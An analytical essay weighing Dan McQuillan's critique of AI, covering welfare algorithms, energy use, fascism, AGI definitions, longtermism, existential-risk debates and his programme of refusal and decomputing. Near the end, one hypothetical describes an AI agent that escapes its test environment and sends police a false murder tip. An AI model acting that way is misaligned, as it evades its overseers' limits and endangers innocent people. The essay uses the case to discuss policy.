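McQuillan has little faith in legal remedies. He told Computer Weekly that he dismisses the hope that good government will regulate AI, because he sees a continuity between present governments and "clearly more fascistic" ones to come. Cabello Fernández-Delgado (2024), in an otherwise admiring review for the *International Journal of Communication*, objects that McQuillan underrates European data protection law, which campaigners have used against large technology companies. The Dutch and Australian welfare cases partly support the objection, since the law worked in both, though far too late for many families. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for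 unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. In Australia, a court challenge ended income averaging in 2019, well before the public inquiry that McQuillan credits with helping to halt Robodebt.

### Language models in public services

Reports of "AI" in welfare rarely say what kind of system is involved. The Nation's *We All Hate AI* cites a claim by the advocacy group TechTonic Justice that every American state now uses AI to decide who is eligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme with 73 million members. That claim covers automated systems in general, so it doesn't show whether language models have begun to do the same harm.

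Two American cases do involve language models. In 2024, journalists at The Markup tested New York City's chatbot for advising businesses and found that it wrongly said landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. A landlord who followed that advice could have denied a poor family a home.

The second case is closer to what McQuillan expected, because officials used an unreliable language model to speed up cuts to a public service. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led for President Trump, had used an OpenAI model to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The model read only the opening pages of each document. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica identified at least two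 dozen contracts on the resulting list that the department had since cancelled. However, people made the final decisions, and the model was used to assess contracts rather than claimants.

No known case involving a language model approaches the scale of the Dutch or Australian scandals. McQuillan's 2023 warning that chatbots would do harm in public services was a reasonable forecast, but he presented the harm as guaranteed.

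### The energy claim

McQuillan also asks whether it is justifiable to burn energy at "eye-watering" rates to run ChatGPT. The phrase probably comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote on Twitter in December 2022 that its "compute costs are eye-watering". Altman was talking about money, and explaining why the company would have to earn some from ChatGPT. One written answer uses little energy. Google put its median text prompt at 0.24 watt-hours in August 2025, and at that rate a billion prompts a day would need about 10 megawatts of continuous power. Training, video and agents that work for hours use far more. The International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected the amount to more than double by 2030. McQuillan's criticism was stronger in 2025, when he objected to Altman's proposal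 for 5-gigawatt data centres, each of which would use 500 times as much power as a billion text prompts a day.

### From sorting people to fascism

In *Resisting AI*, McQuillan uses the historian Roger Griffin's definition of fascism as "palingenetic ultranationalism", a drive for the rebirth of a nation defined by ethnicity. McQuillan adds that fascism becomes a serious force only when ordinary politics seems unable to resolve a crisis and the ruling class turns to fascists to protect its position.

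McQuillan thinks AI makes fascism more likely in three ways. Because it classifies people, it can make a division between "us and them" look like a technical finding. It also lets governments exclude people on a very large scale. And it worsens the social conflicts that, in the book's words, "fascism will claim to solve". He denies that this makes fascism inevitable, and says only that AI "lends itself to 'fascization'".

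Stürmer and Carrigan find this link "more tenuous" than the rest of the book. They argue that McQuillan rarely goes beyond the twentieth-century antifascist critique of bureaucracy, and so overlooks what is specific to AI. The welfare cases support their criticism, since officials in both countries did much of the damage with ordinary rules and simple arithmetic.

Stürmer and Carrigan are more interested in the words "will claim to solve", which imply that AI could help fascism without resembling it, by making people's lives worse and letting fascists exploit their anger. They think McQuillan leaves this idea undeveloped, but it is the easiest part of his argument to test. The economist Thiemo Fetzer, in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), found that support for the right-wing UK Independence Party rose more in the places and among the people that welfare cuts hit hardest. This is evidence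 that austerity helps the radical right. McQuillan would still need to show that AI makes austerity worse, and there is little evidence that it does.

Other reviewers were kinder. Cabello Fernández-Delgado calls the book "almost encyclopedic", and George thinks it rests on a robust understanding of the technology. Schneider is sympathetic but suspects that many readers "will not recognize their own experience with chatbots" in it. He sees the real enemy as the older structures of power that now use the technology.

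*Unlearning Machines*, an article in New Left Review, argues from the left that treating AI as "yet another turn of the neoliberal screw" is unconvincing now that a machine can follow instructions in ordinary language. It recommends dreading AI rather than dismissing it, because a few people, often idiosyncratic, control these abilities. This view fits the AI of 2026 better than McQuillan's picture of failing software, and it gives his fear of concentrated power a firmer basis.

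### Silicon Valley and the far right

McQuillan's "AI as Algorithmic Thatcherism" is named after Margaret Thatcher, the Conservative prime minister who privatised much of British industry in the 1980s. He argues that only a few corporations can afford to train large models, so a public service that adopts one hands control to them, which he calls "privatisation by the back door". He also predicted that a Labour government would promote AI instead of restraining it, and Labour did so in its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. The dependence he describes is real. Dunn (2026), *The silent coup*, a *New Statesman* report on AI in Westminster, reveals that an act of parliament contains text from a language model, and notes that the underlying models come from the United States and China.

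McQuillan's larger prediction dates from June 2023, when he warned of "a convergence between Silicon Valley" and the surge in far-right politics. He developed it in his article on Labour's plan, which he called "a gift to the far right". He argued that Labour was substituting AI for structural reform. He predicted that when AI failed to repair public services, people would grow angrier, and the same systems would help single out people to blame. He also expected the industry to spread its own reactionary ideas, including some investors' belief that democracy has failed.

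Part of this came true within weeks. Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, had spent more than $250 million on the 2024 American election, mostly to help Trump. In January 2025 he took charge of DOGE, and days later he spoke by video to a rally of the far-right Alternative for Germany. In Britain, the right-wing party Reform UK set up its own "DOGE" unit that June, promising to use AI to look for savings in the councils it had won. Reform's unit fits McQuillan's argument well because it combines right-wing populism, spending cuts and AI.

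But Musk and Trump fell out in public in June 2025, and in February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using models from Anthropic, a leading AI company, after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Some companies sought favour with the administration and others fought it, which looks more like businesses dealing with a powerful government than like a shared ideology.

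Opposition to AI has also grown on the American right. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, after a campaign that included his former strategist Steve Bannon. When Trump tried to curb those laws by executive order that December, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected. McQuillan's account of the convergence largely leaves out such opponents. Some of them are nationalists who see the technology companies as a hostile elite, and they may gain more votes by attacking AI than by using it.

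## The case against AGI, longtermism and "AI realism", and for refusal

McQuillan's warning about Silicon Valley and the far right depends partly on what he thinks people in the industry believe. His essay spends only a few sentences on two of their ideas, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and longtermism. He has since said more about both, and about what people should do instead of using AI.

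### AGI and the ranking of people

In the essay, McQuillan calls AGI "inseparable from the kind of hierarchy of intelligence" that has supported ideas of innate supremacy since the days of empire. He argues that AGI treats intelligence as a single quantity that people and machines have more or less of, and that this way of thinking comes from a history of ranking peoples. He concludes that the project of building AGI carries ideas of supremacy with it. In *Predicted benefits, proven harms*, he traces AGI more specifically to "the history of IQ and the eugenics movement".

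People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single common factor explained this, which psychologists call g, for general intelligence. In the simplest version, a person's standardised score on test j is λⱼg + eⱼ, where λⱼ measures how strongly the test depends on g and eⱼ covers everything specific to that test. Two tests that each have λ = 0.7 will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

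*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reviews criticisms of g, the general ability proposed to explain why people's scores on different mental tests correlate. One is that the correlations could have other causes. If two tests each drew equally on ten unrelated skills and shared five of them, their scores would correlate at 0.5 without any general ability. Critics have also called intelligence tests racist, partly because teachers' expectations affect test-takers from different groups differently.

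Some work on AGI borrows openly from this tradition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) describes AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". It scores an AI system on ten abilities, each worth 10%, from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognition. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), that theory places g above all other abilities, and nearly all major IQ tests now follow it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares ways to define AGI and gives this definition a good score partly because it "inherits a century of test construction", which McQuillan would say is the problem with it.

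Other definitions of AGI have little to do with IQ. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to enter an average American home and make coffee. Neither standard requires ranking people by intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that every definition involves value judgements, and OpenAI's implies that other kinds of work matter less. But they warn that AGI's critics risk treating it as a more uniform idea than it is. "Inseparable" is therefore too strong. McQuillan would have a better case against OpenAI's definition if he objected that it leaves out unpaid care.

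Even if a definition does come from IQ testing, that alone doesn't make it wrong. Galton and Pearson developed correlation and regression while promoting eugenics, yet Fetzer used regression to link welfare cuts to votes for the UK Independence Party. A method's history is a reason to check it for surviving bad assumptions. According to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), most attempts to build intelligent systems "hardly examine" that history, so McQuillan is right to raise it. He would still have to show how the old assumptions affect a particular system.

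The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made a much fuller version of the argument in a 2024 paper, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres describe two waves of eugenics. The first began with Galton, and its supporters tried to control who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation. They connect both waves to AGI through transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed. They also find that the seven movements share a preoccupation with IQ and have received tens of billions of dollars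 from a small group of rich supporters. In their abstract, on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page, they write that the movement to build AGI uses the language of safety "to evade accountability".

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. Someone can fear advanced AI without wanting to enhance human beings. Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone working towards AGI shares these world views, but maintain that the ideologies still drive the race to build it. Yet the prospect of profit could drive much of that race without them, and McQuillan himself writes that institutions invest in AI to replace or undermine workers.

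Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on their account of AGI's history. They say that if developers build a system to do anything at all, nobody can design tests to establish what people should and shouldn't use it for. They recommend "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. Developers do test general systems for specific dangers, so this doesn't show that such systems must be unsafe. But no set of tests will cover everything people ask a chatbot to do, and this seems to me a more serious objection to AGI than its origins.

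### Longtermism and existential risk

McQuillan attacks longtermism in one sentence, describing it as a world view in which the vulnerability of millions of ordinary people "counts as nothing" beside the prospects of "a future space-faring super race". Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its supporters argue that future people matter as much as people alive today, that there may be far more of them, and that we can affect their lives.

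Longtermist reasoning does count present people, but future people can outnumber them so heavily that the result is much the same as if it didn't. If the future could hold 100 trillion people, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 100 million lives on average, and a strict longtermist might prefer that to saving a million people now for certain. The calculation relies on a guess about the size of the future and on a probability that nobody can measure. Those are good reasons to distrust it, and better ones than the "super race", which is not part of longtermism.

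Worrying that AI might kill everyone doesn't require longtermism. With about 8 billion people alive today, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Such estimates are little more than informed guesses.

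McQuillan tends to conflate these positions. In *Public policymaking*, an article for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British anti-poverty charity, he defines longtermism as the belief that reaching AGI is all that matters. But many longtermists fear AGI and want to slow its development.

McQuillan explicitly rejected existential risk in *Predicted benefits, proven harms* on 6 June 2023, shortly after leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He wrote that deep learning "isn't on the way to civilisation-threatening superintelligence", and that the focus on existential risk "sucks attention from everyday harms".

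The first of these is a forecast, which McQuillan supported by saying that nothing in AI "even borders on" intelligence. Models have since helped to solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics, so his argument no longer gives a reason to think that superintelligence is far off or harmless, though it may still be either.

### Whether fear of extinction distracts people

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about attention in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the *New York Times*.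 Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits.

In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 on a five-point scale, and of its capability to cause existential harm by 0.28. If McQuillan were right, the headlines should have made people less worried about immediate harms. In the June experiment, the increase for immediate harm was smaller and no longer significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. People in every group in June rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

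One result did fit McQuillan's view. In the May experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after correction (P = 0.051). The effect did not reappear in the larger June sample.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which fear of extinction crowds out a reader's other worries. But participants saw a few headlines once, and attention can also mean newspaper space, research money or ministers' time, which are limited in a way that worry may not be. So a survey about headlines cannot settle McQuillan's complaint, in *Public policymaking*, that the previous UK government downgraded ethics in favour of AI safety. Nor can it settle a related criticism in *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres. *Whose Safety?* argues that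 if only threats to the whole of humanity count as existential, harms that fall mainly on Black people will never qualify, however serious they are.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about extinction had not mobilised the public in a sustained way, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about nearer harms, such as job disruption. This supports McQuillan's choice of subject, but it also suggests that talk of extinction influences the public less than he feared.

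Writers on AI safety reply that the two sets of concerns usually help each other. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the Hoes and Gilardi result and recommends assuming by default that claims of distraction are false. Gilardi concludes more mildly, in the University of Zurich's account of the study, that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

A single case can raise both concerns. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to stay inside a test environment, and the agent gets around the restriction and sends the police a false tip about a murder. A safety researcher would see this as a small failure to control an AI agent. The false tip could also send the police to an innocent person's home, which is very close to the harm McQuillan describes. Stricter limits on what agents may do would help with both problems.

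### "AI realism" and the demand to drop balance

McQuillan calls the resigned belief that ChatGPT is here to stay "AI realism". The term adapts "capitalist realism", the cultural theorist Mark Fisher's name for a widespread sense that no alternative to capitalism is imaginable. In his June 2023 article, McQuillan writes that neither kind of realism is "realistic any more". Carrigan's *Against Dan McQuillan's AI realism and for Holly Lewis's AI realism* traces the idea back through Fisher and the philosopher Slavoj Žižek to the critic Fredric Jameson, who remarked that people find it easier to imagine the ruin of the earth than the end of late capitalism.

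The belief McQuillan criticises combines a forecast that chatbots will last with hopelessness about how they are used. He is right that people often treat the forecast as if it settled the matter, and that companies benefit when they do. But someone can expect chatbots to last without feeling hopeless about how schools or benefit offices use them, just as someone can expect cars to remain common for decades and still campaign for a street without them.

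McQuillan's demand that writers drop "balance" depends on his claim that AI's harms "have been empirically demonstrated" while its social benefits are "still speculative". He repeated the claim almost word for word in June.

This is now wrong as a statement about AI in general. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening in about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, though this difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had also shown that using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

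The Swedish cancer screening system analyses X-ray images for one purpose and is not a language model, so the trial doesn't show whether ChatGPT does any good. But McQuillan cannot easily dismiss the trial on that ground, because most of his own evidence of harm also comes from systems that aren't language models, such as the Dutch fraud score. If he counts that evidence against AI, he should also count the trial in its favour.

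The demand contains a sound complaint. A reporter who weighs a family's wrongly cancelled benefits against a cure that AI might find one day is comparing a fact with a hope. Asking for the same standard of evidence on both sides would fix this, and would exclude many of the industry's promises and some of McQuillan's forecasts.

### Socially useful production, people's councils and decomputing

McQuillan's alternative begins with "socially useful production", meaning technology that starts from what communities need. He gives no source for the phrase in the essay. In Britain it is best known from the Lucas Plan of 1976, in which Lucas Aerospace workers facing job losses proposed that the company make products such as kidney machines and heat pumps instead of relying on military contracts.

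People's councils would make these choices. The essay mentions them only briefly and refers readers to *Resisting AI* for the programme. Since 2024 McQuillan has made them part of a larger strategy he calls decomputing. In *Public policymaking* he defines it as depending less on large-scale computing, giving affected communities as large a part in decisions as possible, and recognising that calculation cannot replace judgement. HOLO's *Dan McQuillan Considers the (Terrible) Ecology of AI* (2024) quotes him describing it as "a logic for resisting datacentres".

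Data centres are the clearest case for decomputing because they use resources that other people need. McQuillan writes that the Greater London Authority had to halt applications for new housing in West London when data centres took up the available grid capacity. The notice for his March 2026 talk at Western University (2026) extends the point from data centres to the "re-socialisation" of all of society's energy and water. Under decomputing, residents would decide whether electricity goes to homes or servers, a choice that companies and planners now largely make.

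He applied the same thinking to his own workplace in a seminar at Goldsmiths on 11 June 2025. McQuillan (2025), in *The role of the University is to resist AI*, bases his argument on *Tools for Conviviality* by the social critic Ivan Illich. Illich counted institutions such as schools among a society's tools, and thought that good tools leave people able to act for themselves. McQuillan argues that "fifty years of neoliberalism" had made education standardised and machine-like before ChatGPT arrived, so nobody should be shocked when students hand their thinking to a machine. His argument implies that banning chatbots would not be enough to repair a university.

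The most recent version is *Beyond AI*, a paper McQuillan posted in September 2026. In it, he treats AI as a symptom of deeper contradictions and combines decomputing with "degrowth", the deliberate shrinking of economic activity, and "deautomatisation". He also draws on British cybernetics, the post-war study of self-regulating systems, and on "destituent power", which roughly means draining institutions of their authority instead of taking them over. He wants communities to reclaim the infrastructure they depend on, even if the wider system collapses. He fairly describes his case that this is possible as a "plausibility argument". He still assumes, as he did in his 2023 essay, that AI is "unable to deliver on its promises".

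McQuillan's programme also contains an unresolved tension. He wants communities to decide which technologies to use, but he has already decided that they should resist AI. A people's council of patients might look at the Swedish trial and ask for AI-supported screening. If McQuillan accepted their vote, his position would be democratic control of AI, which many people who reject his view of the technology could support. If he didn't, the councils would have much less power than he promises them.

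### Whether refusal can work

Some of McQuillan's sharpest critics share his politics. In Spectre's *Toward AI Realism* (2024), Holly Lewis uses "AI realism" differently, to mean a sober study of how the technology works, what it can do and where it is heading. Lewis agrees that companies build large models for profit, and that the models learn from what people have produced under capitalism, but criticises "AI debunkers", who dismiss the technology as hype and change their standards whenever it improves. Lewis wanted to track AI's effects over months and years, and in June 2024 described the models' reasoning as "still weak", a judgement that someone following that method would have revised since.

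Carrigan prefers Lewis's sense of "AI realism" to McQuillan's. He thinks that Fisher's "capitalist realism" had become more a slogan than an analytical concept, and that it leaves people with a "suffocating sense of inertia". He liked the first half of *Resisting AI*, which seemed to be doing what Lewis recommends, but found the second half much less interesting. He also doubts that debunkers can keep explaining away what these systems do without falling into "anti-empiricism", a refusal to let evidence count. His charge is against debunkers in general. It fits McQuillan's statements about what AI can't do, but not his work on welfare, which relies on documented cases.

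In his 2026 post *What is AI criticism for?*, Carrigan asks what would have happened if academics had unanimously rejected language models from the start. He thinks it would have made little difference even inside universities, because free or cheap online services spread among students through friends and advertising, without their lecturers' approval. He compares these services with social media, which many people can criticise fluently while continuing to post. He would like critics to help people deal with AI in practice, which can include avoiding it altogether. Carrigan doesn't name McQuillan in the post, and says he isn't sure he still stands by the argument, which he had cut from a book.

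The thought experiment gives reason to doubt that universities could stop ChatGPT by disapproving of it. It is less convincing where a single body makes the decision. Students can open a chatbot without a lecturer's permission, but a welfare department has to choose to buy a fraud-scoring system, and a data centre usually needs planning permission. Refusal could work in those cases, which are also where McQuillan's evidence of harm is strongest.

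In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect AI to be transformative in the way electricity was, but think its effects will be limited by how fast people and organisations can change. They therefore recommend making society more resilient. Their argument supports McQuillan's concern with institutions without depending on AI failing. But it also assumes that existing institutions can adapt, and he has little confidence that they can.

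Opposition to AI has grown. In *Down with AI doom*, Devlin (2026) describes a report by the institute she leads at King's College London. The report found resistance among the British public to the rapid spread of chatbots and other AI. Seventy per cent of those surveyed thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI. This resembles the powerlessness McQuillan calls AI realism, but Devlin thinks it feeds resentment as well as resignation. She points to copyright lawsuits, marches against data centres, and tens of thousands of letters to members of parliament about access to private data.

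Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, from October 2026, describes a movement that includes scientists, artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren. Laiba Rehman, one of its members, has paused her astrophysics studies at the University of Leicester because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. She volunteers for PauseAI, which wants to halt AGI development until effective regulation is in place, and has helped organise an emergency protest. She joined the kind of resistance McQuillan called for because of a fear he dismissed as a distraction.

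These accounts show that people are organising, but not that fewer people are using AI. The opponents also disagree about the technology, since McQuillan thinks it cannot do what its makers promise and Rehman fears that it soon will. They could still campaign together against a data centre, but would find it harder to agree on what should follow. PauseAI would let development resume under effective regulation, and McQuillan does not trust governments to provide that.
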